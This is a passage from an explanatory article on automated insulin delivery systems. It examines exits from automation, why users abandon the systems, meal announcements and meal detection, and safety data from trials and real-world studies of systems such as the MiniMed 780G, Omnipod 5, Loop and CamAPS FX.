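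The exit could also remove a protection unrelated to the original problem. In manual mode, the 670G could suspend insulin before or during a low, but Medtronic told users that they had to turn this feature on in a setup screen after an exit. If high glucose had caused the exit, a user with a working sensor could therefore have no automatic suspension when their glucose was falling a few hours later.

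The pump's settings may not suit manual mode either if they were adjusted for automation. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (Vijayanand, Stevenson and colleagues, 2022) notes that young people on these systems generally need a carbohydrate ratio about 15% stronger than in manual mode, because the algorithm holds back insulin in response to recent doses. Suppose a child needs one unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate in manual mode, and the clinic has changed this to one unit for every 8.5 grams to suit the algorithm. For a 60-gram meal, the pump now recommends 7.1 units instead of 6. If automation stops and nobody changes the ratio back, the extra 1.1 units could lower glucose by about 40 mg/dL more in someone whose glucose falls 40 mg/dL per unit. Vijayanand and colleagues therefore advise clinics to review all the pump's settings, including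 those that automation normally ignores.

### How often automation stops

In a study of 58 people aged 7 to 63 who had used the 670G for three months, two weeks of pump data contained an average of four exits from automation a week. About one exit in six had no recorded explanation. Of the rest, sensor problems accounted for 39%, high glucose for 23%, users turning automation off for 16%, and maximum or minimum delivery for 13%. Participants still spent 85% of their time in automation, so many of the exits must have been fairly short.

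Medtronic designed the next algorithm partly to reduce exits from automation. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) reports the algorithm's pivotal trial, which had no control group. In the trial, 157 adolescents and adults used the algorithm for about three months. They averaged 1.2 exits a week and spent 95% of their time in automation. Adolescents averaged 1.6 exits a week, compared with 1.1 for adults.

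In everyday use the rate was slightly lower, at 0.9 exits a week, of which users started 0.5 and the system 0.4. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* (Da Silva, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) reports these figures from data uploaded by 4,120 users in nine countries, covering an average of 54 days each.

The fall from four exits a week to 0.9 seems to be almost entirely in automatic exits. In the 670G study, users turning automation off accounted for 16% of the explained exits, also about 0.5 a week. The system caused most of the others, around three a week. The comparison is rough because some exits were unexplained, and the two groups of users may have differed in other ways.

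A system can have fewer automatic exits without having fewer problems with its data. Da Silva and colleagues explain that Medtronic changed the conditions for an exit to reduce the burden on users, so the same sensor fault might have ended automation on the 670G but not on the 780G. Omnipod 5 would have zero exits by this measure however often it lost its sensor. The 780G analysis also has no data on how many people stopped using the system, and it excluded anyone with fewer than ten days of readings.

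In the pivotal trial, 0.3 of the 1.2 exits a week came after the user had not calibrated the sensor, and 0.2 came after the sensor had expired. About 40% of exits therefore resulted from missing routine tasks that somebody could have done earlier in the day.

About a quarter of the exits happened overnight, which the trial defined as midnight to 6 a.m., so exits were roughly as common per hour at night as in the daytime. At that rate, a user would have an overnight exit every three or four weeks. Nobody in the trial had severe hypoglycaemia during the study phase, but Carlson and colleagues had required every participant to have a caregiver in the same building at night. They had also excluded people who don't feel their blood sugar getting low. An unnoticed exit is most dangerous for those people, especially if they live alone.

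### Why people gave up on the 670G

Many people stopped using automation altogether. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) reports that 33% of the children and adults who started the 670G had stopped using automation by 12 months. In another study, 30% of children and young adults had given up the system within six months, according to Healio's *High discontinuation rate for artificial pancreas among youths with type 1 diabetes* (2020). Cari Berget, who worked on that study, said the "perceived high workload" could make it hard for young people to keep using the system. Among a separate group of first-time users, nearly a fifth had stopped, mainly because of the system's technical demands, according to the Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019).

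In a study by Vijayanand and colleagues, ten of the 71 children who started the 670G at a hospital in Perth stopped using it, six of them in the first six months. The others used automation less over time. Among the children with suitable glucose data, the share of time in automation fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months.

Thirty-eight families answered a questionnaire. The most common complaints, from 12 families each, were that the system often exited automation and that parents could no longer monitor remotely. Ten families said alarms disrupted sleep, and five reported too many false alerts. The five respondents who had stopped using the system mentioned alarms, broken sleep, workload and the effect on daily life. Yet 23 families liked the better overnight glucose control, and time in range at six months was still about 6 percentage points higher than before the children started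 using the system.

People also give many reasons for stopping besides exits from automated mode. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes Care* (Nefs, 2022) lists problems with supplies and reimbursement, discomfort from wearing the devices, fear, and disappointment with the results. People who started with higher long-term glucose tended to use the algorithm less, although they had more to gain from it. Nefs also describes a survey of 874 people who used or were starting do-it-yourself systems, in which only 5% said they had stopped within a year. People who build their own system are unusually motivated, so this doesn't show that the design of commercial systems makes more people stop.

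Later systems seem to have kept people in automation for longer. *Closed-loop systems* (Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton, 2024) reports that real-world users of the 670G spent between 63% and 90% of their time in automation, compared with 90% to 99% for the 780G and several other systems. Comparisons between separate groups of users are weak evidence, but the FLAIR trial compared the 670G directly with Medtronic's newer algorithm. The 113 participants, aged 14 to 29, used each for 12 weeks. Time in range was 67% with the newer algorithm and 63% with the 670G, and time spent with low glucose was the same. The newer algorithm also produced fewer alerts, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems* (Boughton and Hovorka, 2021). Medtronic had also made other changes, including adding automatic correction boluses, so the trial can't isolate the effect of fewer exits from automation.

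### Two severe lows after a lost connection

Exits and interruptions might themselves also be dangerous. The most direct evidence comes from the home trials pooled by Thabit and colleagues. Twenty-four adults and 16 adolescents used an early, overnight-only closed-loop system for three or four weeks, and a sensor with a pump that did not adjust itself for an equal period. The order was random, and nobody monitored the participants remotely.

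The closed loop kept glucose between 3.9 and 8.0 mmol/L (70 and 144 mg/dL) for 59% of the night, compared with 41% in the control period, and participants spent less time with low glucose. But automation stopped unintentionally about once every five nights. More than 60% of the interruptions came from a lost wireless connection to the pump or from missing sensor data.

During the closed-loop period, two adults each had an episode of severe (level 3) hypoglycaemia. Both episodes happened while automation was off, an hour after the pump had lost its wireless connection, but the details make it doubtful that losing automation caused them.

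In both cases the algorithm had already predicted a low and suspended insulin before the connection failed, and it had no stronger action left to take. At most, the interruption could have ended the suspension early. In the control period, participants typically received 6 units between midnight and 8 a.m., or 0.75 units an hour. An hour at a similar rate would eventually lower glucose by about 30 mg/dL in someone with a sensitivity of 40 mg/dL per unit, but most of that fall would have come later because insulin acts slowly. The insulin responsible for the lows was probably in the body before the connection failed.

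Thabit and colleagues identified other likely causes. One participant had been more active than usual during the day, which can lower glucose for hours afterwards. The other had probably given too much insulin by mistake while changing an infusion set overnight. Both had a history of not noticing when their glucose was low, and both recovered fully.

The timing could still be more than a coincidence. If interruptions affected one night in five and were unrelated to severe lows, two severe lows would both fall on interrupted nights only about 4% of the time. But the researchers looked for the pattern after the events, and a common cause could explain it. For instance, handling the pump to change an infusion set might have disturbed the connection as well as led to the extra insulin. Nearly all of the roughly 170 interruptions over the 856 nights of closed-loop use passed without a severe low,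 and two cases are too few to estimate how much risk an interruption adds.

They do show that an interruption can come when someone's blood sugar is already going low and they don't feel it. That person is in no position to take over from the system, whether or not the interruption made the low worse.

### Should the system hand over or carry on?

A wrong sensor should not drive dosing, and this is the main argument for exiting to manual mode. But Safe Basal and Omnipod 5's Limited state already stop using the sensor without that exit, and neither delivers more insulin because of a falsely high reading. If a fingerstick is necessary, the pump can wait for it in a limited mode at least as safely as in manual mode, provided the fixed rate is reasonable.

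A better argument for exits is that some problems need a person. No algorithm can reattach an infusion set, and if the system keeps running without alerting anyone, the fault may go unnoticed until the user is ill. An exit makes the problem hard to ignore, but an alarm can do the same. Experience with the 670G also suggests that people who have to respond too often will eventually turn the system off. They then lose automation's protection every night, including the many nights when the sensor is working.

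Insulet recently accepted this trade-off for prolonged high glucose, one of the harder cases. Omnipod 5 used to sound an "Automated Delivery Restriction" alarm after several hours at maximum delivery, and users then had to leave Automated Mode, according to Close Concerns' *Insulet launches enhanced Omnipod 5 algorithm with 100 mg/dL target*. In the new version, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, the alarm tells users to check their blood glucose, and Insulet says they stay in Automated Mode and keep receiving automatic corrections. The company began rolling out the update to all US users in June 2026.

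The FDA (2025) clearance document describes the update's purpose as improving the user experience and letting people remain in Automated Mode once they have acknowledged the alert. Insulet (2025) listed the update among its most requested features. Neither source gives evidence that sensors had become more reliable. The clearance relied on a simulated trial, but the comparison described was between a new, lower glucose target and real-world results with the old minimum target. The document doesn't report what happens when a sensor reads falsely high and nobody answers the alarm.

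A falsely high sensor reading could be serious. For someone who uses 50 units a day, Omnipod 5 can deliver up to about 3 units an hour above the baseline rate. At a sensitivity of 40 mg/dL per unit, each further hour at that ceiling could lower glucose by another 120 mg/dL. The old rule gave little protection because it withdrew the extra insulin only after several hours at maximum delivery, by which time a person with normal glucose and a faulty sensor would already have received a dangerous amount. If the user still feels well after that long, probably either the high reading is real or the insulin isn't reaching the body. If the reading is real, the old rule withdrew extra insulin from someone who needed it. If the insulin isn't reaching the body, neither rule helps until somebody changes the Pod. The new rule therefore looks like an improvement for most prolonged highs, but Insulet has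 not yet published real-world results to confirm this.

Omnipod 5 still goes into its Limited state after a prolonged suspension. This restarts basal insulin, which protects against ketoacidosis if the sensor has been reading too low. Because the system resumes some insulin while the reading is still low, the accompanying alarm matters. The FDA says that people whose hearing and vision don't allow them to recognise the system's alarms should not use the algorithm. People with normal hearing face the same risk when they sleep through an alarm.

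Systems that rarely hand over control also give their users less practice at taking it. Nefs reports that some people who rely on automation forget key tasks or become worse at counting carbohydrate, and that some are very anxious about managing their own glucose again if the system breaks down. A 670G user had to use manual mode several times a week. The 780G forces an exit from automation about once every two and a half weeks, and an Omnipod 5 user may go for months without one. When the hardware fails completely, that user will have to work out doses by hand, perhaps with basal settings that nobody has checked since setup.

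## Why does the system still ask about meals?

An artificial pancreas can run overnight without human input, but most systems still rely on the user to tell them about meals. Without this meal announcement, the algorithm can respond to food only after glucose has begun to rise, and any insulin it gives then acts too late to prevent much of the rise. An announcement lets the system give insulin earlier.

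### Why feedback is late

Suppose someone starts lunch at noon. The food takes time to digest, and glucose under the skin, where the sensor measures it, lags behind glucose in the blood. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation* (Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports that a meal produced a detectable rise only after about 20 minutes on average. If the pump delivered the full meal dose at 12:20, the insulin would have its peak effect at about 1:40, based on the 79-minute average Ruan and colleagues measured. In practice the algorithm would deliver the insulin more gradually, because a small first rise might be sensor noise or a snack.

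*The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this delay in 20 adolescents who already used a MiniMed 780G or a Tandem pump with Control-IQ. Each ate twelve test breakfasts at home, all containing about 30 grams of carbohydrate. They announced six of the meals to the pump and took the usual bolus before eating, and they did not announce the other six.

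| Average result | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in glucose after two hours (mg/dL) | 31 | 72 |
| Peak glucose (mg/dL) | 182 | 226 |
| Time in range over four hours | 83% | 67% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL over four hours | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Rise in glucose after four hours (mg/dL) | 2 | 5 |

Both pumps brought glucose back to roughly where it started within four hours, whether or not breakfast was announced. Unannounced breakfasts led to less time with low glucose, but glucose peaked higher and spent about 40 more minutes out of range after each one. The breakfasts were also fairly small, at 30 grams.

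After unannounced breakfasts, glucose rose by 56 mg/dL in two hours among 780G users and by 87 mg/dL among Control-IQ users. The difference fits the algorithms' limits, since the 780G can give a correction every five minutes and Control-IQ only one an hour. But the comparison included only ten users of each pump, the two groups wore different sensors, and the pumps were not randomly assigned.

In control engineering, feedback is a response to a measured error, and feedforward is an action based on advance knowledge of a disturbance. *Unannounced Meals in the Artificial Pancreas* (Ramkissoon, Herrero and colleagues, 2018) describes meal and exercise announcements as triggers for feedforward actions. For most systems, ADCES recommends giving the meal bolus 10 to 15 minutes before eating. In the lunch example, a bolus at 11:45 would take effect 35 minutes sooner than one at 12:20, and the pump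 could safely give much more of the insulin at once because the user would have told it that food was coming.

### What the user tells the system

Announcing a meal differs from approving a dose because the user gives the system information it could not otherwise get in time.

Most hybrid systems require both information and approval from the user at mealtimes. The user enters the grams of carbohydrate, the pump calculates a dose, and the user approves it. Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 users can also change the suggested dose, though ADCES generally advises against it. The iLet needs only information. Its users choose breakfast, lunch or dinner and say whether the amount of carbohydrate is "usual for me", "more" or "less". The iLet then calculates and delivers the dose, and the user cannot give a manual bolus.

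A carbohydrate count in grams leaves out protein and fat, even though it looks more exact than "usual". In the CRUMB study, half of the breakfasts were bread and jam and half were bread and cured beef, with nearly the same carbohydrate but 15 grams more protein in the beef breakfast. When participants announced the correct carbohydrate count, glucose rose by 18 mg/dL in two hours after the jam breakfast and by 44 mg/dL after the beef. Fat also changes the glucose response to a meal. The twiist system lets users add a rough absorption time to the carbohydrate count by choosing a picture of a lollipop (30 minutes), a taco (three hours) or a pizza (five hours).

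When a user announces exercise, the system usually changes its glucose target instead of giving a dose. Omnipod 5's activity feature raises the target to 150 mg/dL and cuts automatic doses by about half for one to 24 hours. Control-IQ aims for 140 to 160 mg/dL during exercise, and the 780G aims for 150 mg/dL and stops giving automatic corrections. The iLet has no exercise target, so its users can only pause insulin.

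Announcing exercise early matters because the pump cannot remove insulin already in the body. Aerobic exercise can lower glucose within 45 minutes, according to ADA Meeting News' *Automated insulin delivery systems require manual adjustments for exercise, high-fat meals* (2022), a report on an expert panel. Panel speaker Laurel Messer cited advice to reduce basal insulin 90 minutes before starting. Changing the glucose target just as exercise begins is therefore too late to do much about the first half-hour.

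### How OpenAPS steps back after a bolus

People usually take a bolus when they are about to eat, so it can also serve as a meal announcement. OpenAPS therefore avoids cutting basal insulin just after a bolus, a feature called "bolus snooze".

Suppose a user at 120 mg/dL takes 6 units for lunch. Each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, and the target is 100. The usual forecast is 120 − (40 × 6), or −120 mg/dL, an impossible value that would normally make OpenAPS stop the basal flow. Before it does so, it calculates a second figure:

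*snooze glucose = eventual glucose + (insulin sensitivity × bolus insulin on board)*

This adds back the 240 mg/dL that the bolus took off and gives 120. Since that is above the target, OpenAPS leaves the basal rate alone. (The real calculation adds back slightly more.)

To calculate this allowance, OpenAPS assumes that the bolus wears off twice as fast as it really does. Suppose glucose is later 140 mg/dL and 4 units are still active, but the allowance counts only 2. The snooze figure is now 140 − 160 + 80, or 60 mg/dL, which is below target, so OpenAPS can reduce the basal rate again. The algorithm therefore gives the user's bolus decision the most weight just after the bolus and returns to normal over the next hour or two.

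If the user takes the bolus and then gets called away from the table, OpenAPS starts cutting insulin later than it would without the snooze. The designers accepted some delay in this rare case to avoid counteracting nearly every meal bolus.

### Does the carbohydrate count have to be precise?

Many people are bad at counting carbohydrates. Earlier research cited by Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues found that people overestimated the carbohydrates in 49% of meals with less than 30 grams and underestimated them in 64% of meals with 60 grams or more. The algorithm can add insulin after an underestimate, but after an overestimate it can only withhold insulin it has not yet delivered.

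Three randomised trials have compared counting carbohydrates with choosing a rough meal size. *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* (Laesser, Piazza and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest and discusses the other two, by Petrovski and colleagues and by Haidar and colleagues. The Petrovski results below come from the review *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery*.

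| Trial | System | Participants | Duration | Time in range, rough size | Time in range, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laesser and colleagues | CamAPS FX | 43, aged 12 to 20 | Three months of each method | 69.9% | 70.7% |
| Petrovski and colleagues | MiniMed 780G | 34, aged 12 to 18 | Three months, in separate groups | 73.5% | 80.3% |
| Haidar and colleagues | Research device | 30 adults | Three weeks of each method | 70.5% | 74.1% |

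In the CamAPS FX trial, Laesser and colleagues set each person's "medium" meal to the average in a three-day food record. A snack was 25% of that, a small meal 50% and a large meal 150%. Adjusted time in range was only 0.6 percentage points lower with these rough sizes than with carbohydrate counting (95% confidence interval, 2.4 points lower to 1.1 points higher). Participants spent 1.8% of the time below 70 mg/dL with rough sizes and 1.9% with counting.

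Even when counting carbohydrates, the participants were off by an average of 23 grams per dish in a picture quiz before the trial, usually guessing too low. The algorithm appears to have compensated for inaccurate announcements, since it delivered 2.7 more units of insulin a day when participants announced rough meal sizes, while the insulin from boluses hardly changed.

The design of the 780G trial favored carbohydrate counting. Petrovski and colleagues excluded anyone whose estimates were off by more than 20% and repeatedly adjusted participants' treatment. People in the rough-size group also gave fewer meal boluses, 3.7 a day compared with 5.1, so unannounced meals may explain some of the 6.8-point gap. Haidar and colleagues used the same size categories for everybody, so "30 to 60 grams" might have been a big lunch for one participant and a small one for another.

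These results suggest that rough meal sizes can work nearly as well as carbohydrate counting if the sizes suit the person and the algorithm adapts. Similarly, in everyday use of another system, made by Diabeloop, 1,958 adults spent 69.7% of the time in range on days when they chose sizes and 70.7% on days when they counted. In the iLet's main trial, time in range was 65% with the iLet and 54% in the control group, according to Kadiyala and colleagues. That trial is less informative about sizes versus counting because nobody in it used an iLet with carbohydrate counting.

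CamAPS FX users gave almost the same satisfaction scores whether they chose a rough meal size or entered a number. Laesser and colleagues point out that both methods took about as many taps. Users choosing a size also still had to remember to do it before every meal.

### Trials without any announcement

*Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026) reports the CLOSE IT trial, the longest randomised comparison of announced and unannounced meals. All 73 adults announced meals to AAPS for 12 weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 36 of them to stop announcing meals and 37 to continue, for another 12 weeks.

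In the last two weeks of the trial, time in range averaged 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment for each person's earlier results, it was 2.2 percentage points lower without announcements, or about half an hour a day. The confidence interval ran from 6.2 points worse without announcements to 1.7 better. The two groups did not differ significantly in time with low glucose, according to the conference abstract *Closed Loop Open SourcE In Type 1 diabetes trial (CLOSE IT)*. HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over the previous few months, stayed at 6.9% in the group that stopped announcing.

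The researchers had decided in advance that a loss of up to 7 points would count as "non-inferior", meaning not unacceptably worse, and the result met that standard. That is a generous allowance, equal to an hour and 40 minutes a day. Laesser and colleagues allowed only 5 points, and CLOSE IT would have failed under that limit because its data are compatible with a loss of 6.2. The trial also excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, who would presumably find it easiest to do without meal announcements. A 12-month follow-up is planned. According to its entry in the ANZCTR trial registry, 12 weeks was too short to show how people would fare in long-term use.

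*Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller trial, Pancreas4ALL, in which 16 adolescents at a camp each used a version of AAPS for three days with carbohydrate counts, three days with rough meal sizes and three days with no meal announcements. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% with all three methods. Glucose was below 54 mg/dL for 1.05% of the time with carbohydrate counting and 0.0% with the other two. Three days per method is too short to establish small differences, and a camp is an easier setting than ordinary life, but the trial showed no sign that leaving out announcements caused more lows.

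Two other trials tested CamAPS HX, a system designed to work without meal announcements, one in 26 adults and the other in 24 adolescents. All participants had started with glucose above recommended levels. Both trials compared eight weeks on the system with eight weeks on the participants' usual pumps, so they can show whether automation helps people who struggle with their current treatment, but not what meal announcements would have added.

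Users of these systems keep some control. According to *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, participants could raise or lower the glucose target and use "Boost" or "Ease Off" to temporarily increase or decrease insulin delivery. The researchers also trained them to use a bolus calculator for safety. The companion paper, *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents*, reports that Boost and Ease Off were optional and that participants were told not to use them routinely.

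### Can software detect the meal instead?

An algorithm designed to recognise meals might respond faster than one that only corrects high glucose. Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues trained a neural network to detect meals and estimate their size from the previous two hours of glucose and insulin data. In a test, 13 adults ate breakfast without announcing it, once with the detector and once with an ordinary control algorithm.

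The detector found 20 of 24 meals (83.3%), after 25.9 minutes on average. With so few meals, the true rate could be anywhere from 63% to 95%. One of the meals it missed was high in fat, which made glucose rise slowly. Over the four hours after breakfast, participants spent 10.8 percentage points less time above 180 mg/dL with the detector. Their glucose was much the same with or without it for the first two hours, so the detector shortened the period of high glucose but did not prevent it.

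To allow for the delay, the system also reduced the recommended dose by 1% for every minute since the estimated start of the meal. For 30 grams of carbohydrate at 10 grams per unit, the full dose is 3 units. If the user accepted the recommendation 25 minutes after the estimated start, the dose was 2.25 units, and at 45 minutes it was 1.65 units. A person confirmed every dose in the trial and could change it, so the trial didn't test fully automatic dosing.

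The software also made four false detections. In one, a participant had eaten carbohydrate to treat low blood sugar, and the software mistook the resulting rise for a meal. Giving insulin for that rise could cause a second low, which the user would treat with more carbohydrate. The researchers planned to switch detection off whenever a user reported such a snack, so users would still have to report some food to a system meant to work without food announcements.

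Other detectors have similar limits. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies and found that detectors typically caught 88% of meals, taking about 29 minutes on average. More than half of the studies used only simulated patients. Catching more meals did not reliably improve glucose control. In one simulation, a detector caught 93% of meals after 40 minutes, but time in range was 83%, compared with 91% when the simulated patients announced their meals.

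A faster detector needs a signal other than glucose. One in the review used a wrist sensor to recognise eating movements within five or six seconds. That removes nearly all of the delay, but the meal has already started by then, and the movements alone don't show how much carbohydrate it contains. Another model learned people's habits from their pump records and predicted their mealtimes, with about one false prediction every four days. If a pump gave a full meal dose for each prediction, the user would regularly get insulin for meals they never ate.

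### Missing, late and false announcements

Lo Presti and colleagues attribute missed boluses to forgetting, burnout, mental overload and the stigma of taking insulin in front of others. Missing one for a snack does little harm, because earlier studies they cite found that existing systems can cope with about 20 grams of unannounced carbohydrate. Users who remember halfway through a larger meal have to decide whether to announce it late.

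A late meal announcement can be worse than none. ADCES tells iLet users not to announce a meal more than 30 minutes after eating. It doesn't give a reason, but the likely one is double dosing. Suppose a user needs 6 units of insulin for dinner but announces it an hour late. The iLet can correct rising glucose every five minutes, so by then it may already have delivered 2 units. If it then gave the full meal dose, the user would get 8 units instead of 6. At 40 mg/dL per unit, the extra insulin would lower glucose by 80 mg/dL, mostly after the food had stopped raising it.

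A late announcement is still true, but the system has to account for its age. The twiist system lets users change the time of a meal they enter late, and the experimental meal detector reduced the dose for each minute of delay. ADCES describes the iLet's announcement as only a meal type and a size, so a cut-off is the simplest way to keep out old information. The iLet also adjusts its meal doses based on previous meals, so badly timed announcements could distort later doses too.

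False meal announcements are harder to guard against. Some 780G users enter "fake carbs" to get more insulin. At a ratio of 10 grams per unit, entering 20 grams produces 2 units of insulin, which could lower glucose by 80 mg/dL if there is no food to offset it. ADCES similarly warns iLet users against announcing a nonexistent meal to bring down high glucose, because it increases the risk of lows and disrupts the system's learning.

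Both systems may encourage false meal entries because users cannot increase a dose themselves. Someone who has been at 250 mg/dL for two hours and wants more insulin can get it only by reporting food. On Control-IQ, Omnipod 5 and twiist, the user can give a correction bolus, which the pump records as a correction. The Boost function in CamAPS HX also lets users request more insulin without reporting food. These options remove one reason for false entries, but none of the trials tested whether they make such entries less common.

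### How much is the announcement worth?

How much time in range people lose when they don't announce meals depends heavily on the algorithm. In the CRUMB study, they lost about 40 minutes per breakfast. If three meals a day had the same effect, the loss would be nearly two hours, or 8% of the day. CLOSE IT found a loss of about half an hour a day. AAPS, the system used in CLOSE IT, can respond to unannounced meals with frequent microboluses, while the two commercial pumps in CRUMB were designed for users who announce their meals. Also, the comparison group in CLOSE IT announced meals in ordinary life, presumably with some mistakes, whereas CRUMB participants knew exactly what was in each breakfast.

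For adults with a well-adjusted open-source system, announcing meals seems to increase time in range modestly, without clearly protecting against lows. Most people don't have such a system. AAPS has many settings, and Lal and colleagues say that few specialists know how to adjust them well.

Commercial systems are starting to work without meal announcements. In January 2026, CamDiab announced European approval for an algorithm that needs neither carbohydrate counting nor pre-meal insulin (*Approval granted for the world’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm*, 2026). mylife Diabetes Care (2026) introduced it in March as CamAPS Liberty, an optional mode in the CamAPS FX app. Diabetes Times' *CamAPS Liberty®* describes it as a complement to a person's usual routine, for periods such as travel, stress or busy work. It is not recommended in pregnancy or for children under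 13, because nobody has studied it in those groups. The trade publication Close Concerns asked how its results compare with the standard mode and what happens when something fails (*mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*).

Medtronic's early results are less encouraging. Its Vivera system achieved less time in range without meal announcements in feasibility studies presented in 2026, according to Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in T2D*. Insulet is developing its fully closed-loop system for type 2 diabetes, in which most people still make some insulin. In a study of 36 adults with type 2, time in range reached 64%, Hospital Management reports. Insulet plans to apply for US clearance in 2027, according to MedTech Dive.

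Dropping meal announcements also makes the system depend more on its glucose sensor. If the sensor fails just before dinner, a user who normally announces meals can still take a bolus based on the carbohydrates in the meal. A system that relies on glucose alone has nothing to respond to until the readings return, and its fallback basal rate is far too low to cover a meal.

Users will probably still have to announce exercise after they can stop announcing meals. An unannounced meal sends glucose high for a few hours and the algorithm can add insulin, but unannounced exercise may send glucose low when there is already too much insulin in the body. People who use AAPS without announcing meals still have to tell it about activity and illness, which Lal and colleagues note is harder to remember because it comes up less often than eating.

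## How safe have these systems been, and what still goes wrong?

Dose limits, fallback modes and meal announcements work well together. In randomised trials, automated systems have typically kept people's glucose in the target range for one and a half to three hours a day longer than other treatments, and severe lows have been rare. But pumps, sensors and phone apps still fail. In recent US recalls, nearly all the injuries came from faults that tend to push glucose up, and a cap on insulin can't prevent such faults.

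### What randomised trials show

Automating insulin delivery is hard in very young children because they eat unpredictably, need tiny doses and often can't tell anyone when they have symptoms of low glucose. In one of the key trials that Kadiyala and colleagues list, 102 children aged 2 to 6 used either Control-IQ or a glucose monitor with an ordinary pump or injections for 13 weeks. Time in range rose by 12.4 percentage points more with Control-IQ, about three hours a day, and time with low glucose was much the same. The Control-IQ group had two severe lows and one case of ketoacidosis, compared with one severe low in the other group. Four trials of CamAPS FX and closely related systems, in people from age 1 to over 60, found gains in time in range of 6.7 to 10.8 points.

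A 2025 trial, *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, compared Medtronic's 670G and 770G systems with injections at 32 centres. Among the 142 participants who started with an HbA1c of 8% or less, those on automation spent about 70 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL than those on injections, a difference of 4.8 percentage points. Some people in the injection group had no glucose monitor, so part of that gain may come from the monitor rather than the algorithm.

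Time in range can mislead because it usually comes from the same sensor that guides the insulin. If a sensor always read 60 mg/dL too low, an algorithm that held the reading near 130 would hold true glucose near 190, and the records would still show excellent control. HbA1c is measured from a blood sample, so a sensor error can't make it look better than it is. In the trial of young children, HbA1c fell by 0.4 percentage points more with Control-IQ, which suggests that the improvement in time in range was real.

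Severe lows and ketoacidosis are rare. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found only 19 severe lows and eight cases of ketoacidosis among 841 young people, too few to compare the risks well with and without automation. The estimated risk of a severe low was 1.7 times as high with automation, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 4.60, so the true risk with automation could be lower or much higher than without it.

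The trials leave open whether automation changes the risk of ketoacidosis. Seven of the eight cases occurred with automation, and the meta-analysis put the rate at 2.24 times that of the control groups, with an interval from 1.13 to 4.42. That interval seems too narrow for eight cases, since a standard approximation for counts of seven and one gives a range of roughly 0.3 to 18. *Efficacy and safety of hybrid closed-loop systems in children*, an August 2026 meta-analysis of trials in children under seven, reached a similar estimate of 2.16, but with an interval from 0.22 to 21.

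Investigators have generally blamed ketoacidosis in artificial pancreas users on the equipment or the way people used it. In *Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes*, a 12-week trial with 86 participants, the only case followed an infusion set failure. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review from August 2026, found that investigators in trials with children traced cases to infusion sets or to people not using the device as instructed, and never to the algorithm.

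This means the algorithm is not at fault, but other parts of the system still could be. An automated system needs a pump and an infusion set, which injections do not require. For a person deciding whether to switch from injections, the risk from the infusion set is therefore part of the risk of automation.

### Loop and other systems in everyday use

Loop is an open-source iPhone app that people install themselves to control an existing pump. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people aged 1 to 71 for six months after they started using it. The researchers gave no guidance on using the app, and participants relied on instructions from the community of users.

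Average time in range rose from 67% to 73%. The gain was larger at night (66% to 76%) than during the day (67% to 72%), as expected for a system that still needs help with meals. HbA1c fell from 6.8% to 6.5%. Time below 54 mg/dL was already short and fell slightly.

Lum and colleagues confirmed 51 severe lows during the study, a rate of 18.7 per 100 person-years (the number expected if 100 people used Loop for a year). Participants recalled 247 in the three months before the study, or 181 per 100 person-years. Loop probably accounts for much less than the full 90% drop. The researchers checked the description of every severe low reported during the study but accepted people's own counts for the earlier period. Some participants may also have started Loop because they had just had a bad spell, which might have passed anyway. The study had no control group to separate these effects from Loop's.

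Lum and colleagues attributed only one of the 51 episodes of severe low blood sugar to Loop, and that one involved no seizure or loss of consciousness. They confirmed no cases of ketoacidosis, though they counted only cases that led to a night in hospital.

The participants were unusual. They already had good glucose control, and 70% of those who gave their household income reported $100,000 or more. The researchers excluded 241 of the 799 people who enrolled, nearly all because they supplied too little data, and up to 14% of the rest may have stopped using Loop before six months. The study shows that motivated people can set up an open-source system and use it safely, but not that most people could.

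*Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, a much larger analysis of CamAPS FX, covered more than 8,600 users and 500,000 days of use. It found 11 severe lows and 13 cases of ketoacidosis, or less than one of each per 100 person-years. The rate of severe lows was about a twentieth of that in the Loop study, but the counting methods may explain much of the difference. Lum and colleagues asked participants about emergencies every week, whereas the CamAPS FX analysis retrospectively counted events that had become known without such prompts.

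In that analysis, seven of the 11 severe lows appeared to follow manual boluses that were too large. A cap on automatic insulin does not apply to those doses, because a person chooses them. Of the 13 cases of ketoacidosis, six occurred while automation was off, and four involved infusion set failures.

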